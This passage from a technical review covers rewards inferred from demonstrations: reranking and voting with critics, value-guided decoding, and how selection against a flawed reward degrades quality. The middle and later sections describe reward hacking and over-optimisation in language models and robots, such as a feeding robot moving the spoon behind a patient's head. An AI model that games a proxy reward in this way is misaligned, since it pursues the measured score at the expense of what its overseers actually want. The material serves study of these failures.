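The largest gain from reranking was 17.4 points, but it came from a policy that had trained poorly. Trained on the dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems, and reranking raised this to 55.7%. The same model trained on the sparse reward solved 85.8% without reranking. If we count only the best policy for each model and subject, reranking changed accuracy by between −1.0 and 6.4 points, with an average gain of 2.3. The failed policy still shows that a reward can rank solutions usefully even when training on it has gone badly.

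Majority voting is a simpler alternative that needs no reward. The system samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Fanconi and colleagues compared the two methods on solutions from the fine-tuned models, which had never been trained on the reward. They also tried choosing the solution with the highest log-probability under the fine-tuned model, and a vote weighted by reward. The table gives the gain over a single solution in percentage points, averaged over three models, two benchmarks (GSM8K and MMLU-Pro), and the three versions of the reward.

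| Solutions sampled | Log-probability | Reward | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

The reward is most useful when there are few solutions to choose from. With 16 solutions, plain voting beat the reward alone in 13 of 18 settings, and weighting the votes by reward added only 0.8 points on average. So for questions with short answers, voting provides most of the benefit of sampling 16 solutions without a reward. Voting doesn't work for essays or poems, which have no final answer to count.

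In the log-probability column, the fine-tuned policy's log-probabilities ranked solutions much less well than a critic trained for the purpose. This matters for the argument that the reward can be discarded because, in theory, an engineer can recover a reward from the policy.

### Other models, other subjects and inserted errors

The reward also worked on solutions from a model it had not helped to train. Fanconi and colleagues used critics based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to rerank solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations of critic, training subject and test subject did better than choosing a solution at random. A critic trained on medical questions raised accuracy on school arithmetic by as much as 13 points, so it had presumably learned some general signs of sound reasoning. Majority voting gained more on the same task, at 15.6 points.

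To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, the researchers changed one number or operator in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the place where the reward dropped most sharply. With the interval reward, the sharpest drop was within seven tokens of the mistake in 66% to 86% of solutions, depending on the model, compared with 52% to 56% expected by chance. The evidence is clearer for the dense reward, whose sharpest drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of solutions, compared with about 12% by chance.

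This was a favourable test, because the critics had been trained on the same kinds of inserted error. The paper gives only examples for mistakes that models make on their own. The dense reward was also the least reliable for training, so an engineer might want to keep one reward for diagnosis and use another to train the policy.

These models are small, and GSM8K, which dates from 2021, no longer challenges leading systems. Qwen3-4B solved only 2% to 4% of harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition after either kind of training, too few for a meaningful comparison.

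### Comparing answers in pairs

Cai and colleagues built RARO, a method that doesn't rely on matching final answers. Its critic is given the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question, writes out its reasoning, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. A critic that judged one answer at a time could do no better than chance once the policy matched the expert.

In the mathematics experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident in its choice. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie, so it still receives a steady reward once its answers are as good as the expert's. Removing the tie option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, from 41.3% to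 38.6%. Showing the critic one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 42.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 66.2% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. RARO also trained models to write poems from a short description, using published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the RARO model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time, and preferred the fine-tuned model's poem to the published one 5.9% of the time.

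The critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers and ran a knock-out tournament in which the critic judged each pair four times and the majority decided the winner. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, a tournament raised a smaller model's accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. In poetry, the larger model's win rate did not improve, staying at 25.0%.

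A critic can help with Countdown, which isn't surprising because checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic. The DeepMath result is more impressive, because Cai and colleagues chose those problems partly for being about as hard to check as to solve. But they did not compare the tournament with majority voting, which might have produced much of the same gain. The tournament also takes a lot of compute, since 16 answers require 15 matches and 60 critic judgements, each with its own written reasoning.

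RARO's critic and policy are the same network with different prompts, so an engineer who deploys the policy also keeps the critic.

### Rewards for open-ended answers

Sun and van der Schaar had earlier used a reward learned from demonstrations for best-of-N selection. They trained a classifier to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from the same model's answers before fine-tuning, then used it to choose among the fine-tuned model's answers. Comparing two versions of one model reduces the risk that the classifier merely detects who wrote the text. Li and colleagues similarly derived their token-level reward by comparing two stages of fine-tuning.

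In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) compared demonstrations directly with a model's answers. Their method, PARED, gives the classifier only eight numbers for each answer, including the answer's length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one classifier on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and another on answers it wrote for children.

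Given a random demonstration and a random answer from a smaller model, the classifiers ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They were much less useful for choosing the best of 16 answers from the smaller model. An AI judge preferred their choice to a random one in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues explain that distinguishing a model's answers from an expert's is a different task from ranking the model's own answers. The 16 candidates also tended to be alike, so there was little difference between them to rank.

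The reward was more useful as a training signal. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons. Further training on a reward learned from the same demonstrations raised this to 85.8%. Training on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings alone instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the improvement depended on what the classifier had learned from the demonstrations.

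However, the researchers kept refitting the classifier as the model changed. When they froze it after the initial fit, the win rate fell to 58.1%. Repeating the better result later would therefore have required the demonstrations as well as the saved classifier, so that the classifier could be refitted.

### Why verifying may be easier than generating

A reward can improve a policy that has already trained on the same data. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain information about people's judgements that was missing from its training data, and sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this puzzle mostly for human preferences, but argues that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. It proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and each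 stage finds its optimum, then training a reward and then a policy on that reward gives the same result as fitting the policy directly.

Their experiments, on writing summaries that people prefer, came out differently. The researchers trained a policy with DPO, which fits the policy directly to human comparisons, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting point. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new comparison for DPO training. This improved even a policy that had already finished DPO training. There were no new human judgements, so the reward model had learned something from the old ones that the policy had missed.

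Extra training steps don't explain the improvement, because policies trained for as many steps on the original comparisons did worse. The amount of new text doesn't seem to explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, and so easier to learn from limited data. In a maze, a learner can infer the reward by seeing that routes reaching the goal without crossing walls beat all the others, but to learn the policy directly, it needs enough data to rank the directions in every cell. Learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generation–verification gap*. The idea is a modern version of Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is the most succinct description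 of a task.

Experiments with reward models of different sizes somewhat support this idea. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Reward models that score a whole summary also predicted human choices more accurately than rewards computed from a policy's log-probabilities, even though both started from the same network. Swamy and colleagues attribute this difference to the log-probability method having to learn a policy, which is harder than learning a reward.

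*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes that explanation. The reward implied by DPO depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers almost unchanged. The implied reward then ranks the correct answer first, although the model will almost never write it. The paper proves that a model can learn to verify answers while its chance of generating a correct one rises by at most a constant factor. If so, the need to generate can't be what makes log-probability rewards less accurate. The theorem doesn't explain away the gains from two-stage training, but it shows how a policy can contain a useful reward without acting on it.

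Verifiers may also have an advantage when experts solve the same problem in different ways. The robotics paper *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theorem about this case. With $n$ demonstrations, an imitator's shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a verifier's error shrinks at about $1/n$. A hundred times as much data would therefore cut the imitator's shortfall by at most a factor of 10 and the verifier's error by a factor of about 100. But the verifier in the theorem learns from demonstrations that come with rewards, which an engineer doing inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have.

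The gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them can also be absent. Checking a fact often requires already knowing it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test on the Natural Questions benchmark in which the language model Qwen-2 showed no gap. The paper argues that other factual tasks do have a gap, but it also cites work on tasks that models perform better than they can check. Some theorists expect the two abilities to converge as models repeatedly improve themselves.

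A verifier may also have to be more capable than the policy it trains. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own answers, with little success, and training on its judgements did not improve the policy. A judge with 32 billion parameters did improve the policy when it was trained on the small model's own answers, but judges of the same size trained on other models' answers did not. A saved reward may therefore not be reusable for training a new model. R-AIRL's critics did transfer between models, but only for choosing among solutions, which is less demanding than training.

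### Steering an answer with a value model

Best-of-N selection can only choose among finished answers. To steer an answer while the model is writing it, an engineer needs a way to score unfinished text. A value model does this by predicting the return from a partial answer. PPO, a common algorithm for training language models on a reward, trains a value model alongside the policy, and engineers usually discard it afterwards. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested what a kept value model could do. Their rewards came from text classifiers and human preferences, but the same question applies to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

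Before writing each token, the method uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore how the text might continue. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds possible next tokens, scores the result with the value model and updates its estimates along the branch. After up to 50 rounds, it chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each option.

One task was to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the requested tone.

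| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO policy, four times as many training steps | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | – |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 91.1% |

These results include a comparison with longer training, which Qi and colleagues' robot experiments lacked. Longer training achieved much, but not all, of what the search did. Scores fell by about six points when the reward model replaced the value model, probably because the reward model had learned to score only complete texts. The best-of-50 row is a weak test of that method because Liu and colleagues used the value model to choose among finished texts, where the reward model would have been the natural choice.

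Gains were smaller on some other tasks. The search cut the toxicity of generated text by a third, but it raised a chatbot's win rate with human evaluators by only five points. By a simple estimate, 50 rounds of search per token also make writing about 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the search tree reduces this.

An engineer who has deleted the value model may be able to replace it. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* trains a value model directly on the preference data that would normally train a reward model. It argues that the two models contain the same information when no new feedback arrives. The paper uses the value model only to train a policy, and its method matches or beats standard ones.

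Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, left the language model's weights alone and trained only a value model to guide it. The guided model chooses each token with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta V(s')}$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. If two tokens are equally likely under the base model, their values are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the guided model picks the better one 73% of the time. The researchers sampled several answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained the value model to predict the scores. They then sampled new answers from the guided model and repeated the process.

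In multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 chose the guided model's responses over the base model's 77.5% of the time. Discarding the value model would undo all of this improvement, because the language model itself is unchanged.

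## When does selecting by the inferred reward make behaviour worse?

A planner or a best-of-N system returns whichever option scores highest. Some options score highly because they are good and others because the reward overrates them, and a larger pool is likely to contain worse overestimates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

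*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when harder selection keeps raising the score while true quality stops improving or falls. Researchers have measured it mainly with rewards learned from human comparisons, but the same basic arithmetic applies to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

### How errors take up the gain

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2. The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the top score averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality $X$ of an answer with score $s$. With error $Z$ and both means at zero, it is

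$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is one half here, so the chosen answer's quality averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 under a perfect reward. If the error's variance were 3, the top score would average 3.5, but the chosen answer's quality would average only 0.88.

Harder selection still helps in this case, because the best of 1,000 answers has an average quality of 2.3. Selection works less well if very large errors are more common. With normally distributed errors, an answer that scores 10 is probably excellent, because a quality and an error both above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as an error above 10. Now suppose the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand answers, while a quality above 5 still occurs only once in 3.5 million. Answers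 that score at least 10 now have an average quality of about 0.3, compared with about 5 when errors are normally distributed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality keeps rising as long as better answers exist.

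Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. A bounded reward would avoid the failure that heavy-tailed errors cause. AIRL's reward is unbounded because it uses the log-odds of the discriminator's probability instead of the probability itself.

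If the reward's errors are independent of quality, they can at worst bring quality back down to that of a random choice. Selection does worse than that only if the reward gives its highest scores to options that are worse than average.

### Measured declines

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, selected answers with the small models and scored the results with the large one. As selection became harder, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain followed

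$$d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

The quantity under the root is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow as the number of samples grows. If quality peaks at $N = 1{,}000$, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost only at about 50 billion samples.

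The amount of data behind the reward limits how much selection can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. It is therefore worth increasing $K$ only in line with $\log M$. As $M$ varied from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve.

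The declines can be much steeper on robots. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a planner that samples 256 plans around a cloned policy and averages them, weighting higher-scoring plans more. Harder search puts more of the weight on the top plans. The table shows the true return.

| Task and training data for the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 480 | 262 |
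| Hopper, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 simulated comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 simulated comparisons | 977 | 319 |

The planner had the true simulator, so errors in the dynamics cannot explain these losses. On HalfCheetah, replacing the inferred reward with the true one raised the return from 884 to 980. Hopper is less clear, because hard search lowered the return even with the true reward. The robot often fell over, and the planner, which looked only 20 steps ahead, did not predict the falls.

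In the worst case, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without seeing the true scores. The researcher's preferences, when expressed, agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Yet with hard search on the resulting reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy alone had opened it in all ten of its runs.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A reward can be accurate on typical behaviour and still be wrong about the option it ranks first. Suppose its average squared error on a model's answers is 0.01, where quality runs from 0 to 1. It could reach that average by giving a score of 1 to a worthless answer that the model writes once in 100 attempts, and scoring every other answer correctly. In 100 samples, the worthless answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and if it appears, it will probably be selected.

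Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a bound on how far best-of-N selection falls short of a good comparison policy. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward, and $C$ is larger when the model rarely writes the answers that the comparison policy favours. With more samples, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss actually grows with $\sqrt{N}$.

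Bakshi and Bose derive a related limit that applies to less strict selection as well. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward's error across the proposed plans. If the planner chooses at random among the best $k$ of $N$ plans, the true gain can differ from the apparent gain by at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.18. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above the mean, but the error can remove up to about 2.9, so no gain is guaranteed. Selecting from the best 64 plans gives a smaller apparent gain, 1.27 on average, but the error can remove at most 0.31 of it, which leaves a guaranteed average gain of about 0.96.

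### Selecting less strictly

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far selection can favour any one answer. It multiplies the answer's original probability by

$$\max\left\{0, \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the amount of caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is bounded, so is this multiplier. An answer that the model rarely writes therefore remains rare, however many samples the engineer draws. Once $N$ is large enough, the method's guarantee does not worsen as $N$ grows further.

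In one test, the small language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each of a set of school arithmetic questions. With the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-N selection lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but did not choose the best $N$ for best-of-N.

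*Soft best-of-N*, a simpler option, samples $N$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the choice less strict. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm sets the strictness of several selection methods. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the true quality from best-of-N selection has at most one turning point as $N$ grows, so an engineer can look for a single peak. Finding it requires some answers whose true quality is known.

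Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested soft selection on a robot policy that follows written instructions. They scored its proposed actions with a hand-written rule in a simulator to which they had added errors. Over 60 tasks, choosing the best of 75 proposals raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%; with an exact simulator, the share was 49.8%. However, in one group of tasks, which the researchers picked because it showed this decline, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75. Soft selection improved the overall rate by about four percentage points for two of the three kinds of simulator error and by one point for the third.

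A safety filter would not have solved the problem. When Khattar and colleagues allowed only actions that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe, unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals increased from five to 75.

For planners, Bakshi and Bose suggest estimating the reward's error from 100 ranked pairs of proposed plans and using that estimate to set the strictness. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it achieved only 86% to 94% of the return that the cloned policy got without any search.

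Staying close to the original policy does not always help. When Gao and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, penalising KL divergence from the original policy had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early. By contrast, SAILOR searches only for corrections to its base policy, and sampling more plans did not make its behaviour worse.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

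Limits on selection treat rare good answers the same as rare bad ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify answers whose reward is likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If it predicts poorly on a new answer, that answer is probably atypical, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

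The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples, then accuracy at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

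The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. But on the two less familiar benchmarks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Using the reward model therefore did more harm than good there, and the penalty only partly compensated for it.

### Discriminators outside their training data

Reusing a saved discriminator carries an extra risk, because it learned to separate the expert's behaviour from that of one particular learner at one stage of training. Suppose the delivery robot mounts the kerb early in training, then stops after the discriminator learns to penalise this. If later updates use only recent trips, they contain no examples of kerb-mounting, and the penalty may fade as the network changes. A planner that uses the saved discriminator could then give a high score to mounting the kerb. IMPLANT's results were worse with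 its longest simulations than with intermediate ones, and errors of this kind may be part of the reason.

The natural remedy is to retrain the reward on what the deployed system does. Bakshi and Bose found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than their other remedies. An engineer who has demonstrations doesn't need anyone to label the trajectories, because the reward can be trained to score them below the demonstrations. SAILOR trains its reward this way. As with GAIL, though, the reward becomes less informative as the system approaches the expert. Retraining doesn't guarantee stable training either. R-AIRL updates its critic as the policy learns, but one of its models still did badly with the reward that scored every token.

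### Rewards for a coincidental feature

A reward can also depend on a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on more than 52,000 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, then trained policies on those rewards.

| Task | Reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
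|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because speed was slightly correlated with success in the data.

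The failed policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the policies that succeeded, so weak optimisation was not the cause. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the misleading input was also the relevant one. A penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty's discriminator.

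*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar failure with rewards that score camera images. Fine-tuning a robot to open a particular drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. The reward scored opening the right drawer higher, but opening the wrong one still scored far above the robot's usual failures, so training turned some of those failures into wrong-drawer openings.

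Discriminators are especially prone to this problem because they can use any difference between the expert's and learner's recordings to tell them apart. If the expert's videos have brighter lighting, a discriminator can succeed by measuring brightness. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) addresses this using the first frames of each recording, before the robot has begun the task. Any difference between expert and learner in those frames is irrelevant to the task, so training discourages the discriminator from telling those frames apart. This improves on GAIL when the designer knows which differences don't matter. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead uses demonstrations from several settings, because a coincidence in one setting may not hold in another.

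### A wrong model of the expert

Even with perfect training and unlimited demonstrations, an inferred reward can be wrong because the algorithm assumes the wrong relationship between the expert's goals and actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three common assumptions: that the expert is optimal, that it chooses better actions more often, or that it balances reward against randomness. Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour and $g$ the rule the expert really follows. The algorithm finds a reward $\hat R$ for which

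$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, for example by ranking all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens only if the expert always behaves as the assumed rule predicts for *some* equivalent reward.

If the expert balances reward against entropy, a wrong guess about its randomness changes only the size of the inferred reward and so can pass this test, but a wrong guess about its patience can fail. Suppose an operator discounts by 0.5 per step, and so takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 three steps later, which is worth only 0.375 to the operator now. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is below 1.4. A robot using this estimate would choose a reward of 2 over the one that is actually 3.

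More demonstrations from the same operator would not correct the estimate. Penalizing uncertainty might not help either, because several rewards inferred under the same wrong assumption can agree. Bakshi and Bose note that their own method similarly cannot detect a bias that the reward shares with the person whose rankings calibrate it.

The worst-case approach of Lazzati and Metelli can help if the engineer enlarges the feasible set to allow for a less capable expert. If the engineer must save one reward without knowing its future use, the same principle means choosing the reward that minimises the greatest distance to any member of the set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this reward may lie outside the set, in which case it would not explain the demonstrations.

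## Does a kept reward help people inspect and correct a system?

A saved reward could be useful to the people responsible for a system even if the system never uses it to choose actions. They could read it to find out what training encouraged, and change it if they disagreed. This requires saving only one reward. A more ambitious proposal is to save a probability distribution over possible rewards and have the system keep updating it, so that the system treats a person's correction as evidence about what the person wants.

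### Reading a saved reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, explain why a reward may be easier to understand than a policy. Their example is a passenger going to the airport in an unfamiliar city, who can't predict the driver's turns but can predict where the car will end up. They expect the difference to grow, because more capable systems will find more complicated ways to achieve goals that stay about as complicated as before.

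Researchers have examined learned rewards with saliency maps and counterfactual inputs. A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input most affect the reward. A *counterfactual input* is an artificial example made to test a guess about how the reward works.

In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward of an agent that moved around a small grid and earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The network received pictures taken before and after each move. The saliency map suggested that it mostly ignored the first picture, although that picture is needed to locate the goal. Since the agent covers the goal on arrival, the researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever the second picture showed no goal. They confirmed this with artificial pictures. The network's output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added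 a second goal, even as the agent reached the first.

The network was trained on correct reward labels, which IRL does not have, and still learned the wrong rule. However, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. The flaw would be disastrous in a grid containing an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would earn its reward by going to that object. The tools exposed the flaw but could not show in which environments it would matter.

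Michaud and colleagues found the same limitation in two Atari games. The learned reward depended mainly on the ball's position in Breakout, which is sensible, but mainly on the score display in Seaquest. Yet policies trained on the learned rewards earned 39% of what policies trained on the true reward earned in Breakout, and 41% in Seaquest. When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout figure fell to 35% and the Seaquest figure rose to 58%, partly because training on Seaquest's true reward also went worse without the score. An auditor who chose the reward that looked more sensible would have picked the one that did worse by this measure.

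Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. Michaud and colleagues likewise warn that their own tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

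Another approach is to learn a reward that people can read from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they fit the demonstrations. An engineer can read the code and test it line by line. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that earlier methods of restricting rewards to a readable form, such as decision trees, sometimes made them less accurate. However, policies trained on GRACE's rewards performed strongly in simulated robot and phone-control tasks.

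### Measuring how far a reward is from the truth

Researchers usually evaluate an inferred reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Poor behavior may come from the training rather than the reward, and a flawed reward may still produce good behavior until the environment changes.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare rewards directly. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping by converting each reward $R$ to a standard form:

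$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the first term falls and $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

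$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. In the left/right environment, a bonus for arriving at A that is taken back on leaving would not affect the distance, but a bonus for pressing "left" would affect it if the comparison includes cases in which "left" leads elsewhere.

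Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return a policy can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even under new dynamics. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the size of the reward. It requires the chosen transitions to cover whatever the two optimal policies would do.

They tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, measured on two sets of transitions, followed by returns under the true reward. "Mirage" is an artificial reward that equals the true one except at a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

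| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | AIRL's own policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
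| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The AIRL results give reason not to trust a saved reward just because it produced a good policy. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed, even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only for the movements AIRL's own policy made. Fu and colleagues had reported good results from retraining on the state-only reward, so whether retraining works may depend on implementation details.

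EPIC detected the bad AIRL rewards, but it missed Mirage when the comparison used only random movement, which rarely reaches the far side of the wall. Computing EPIC in its standard form also requires scoring transitions outside the reward's training data, where a learned reward is often inaccurate, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

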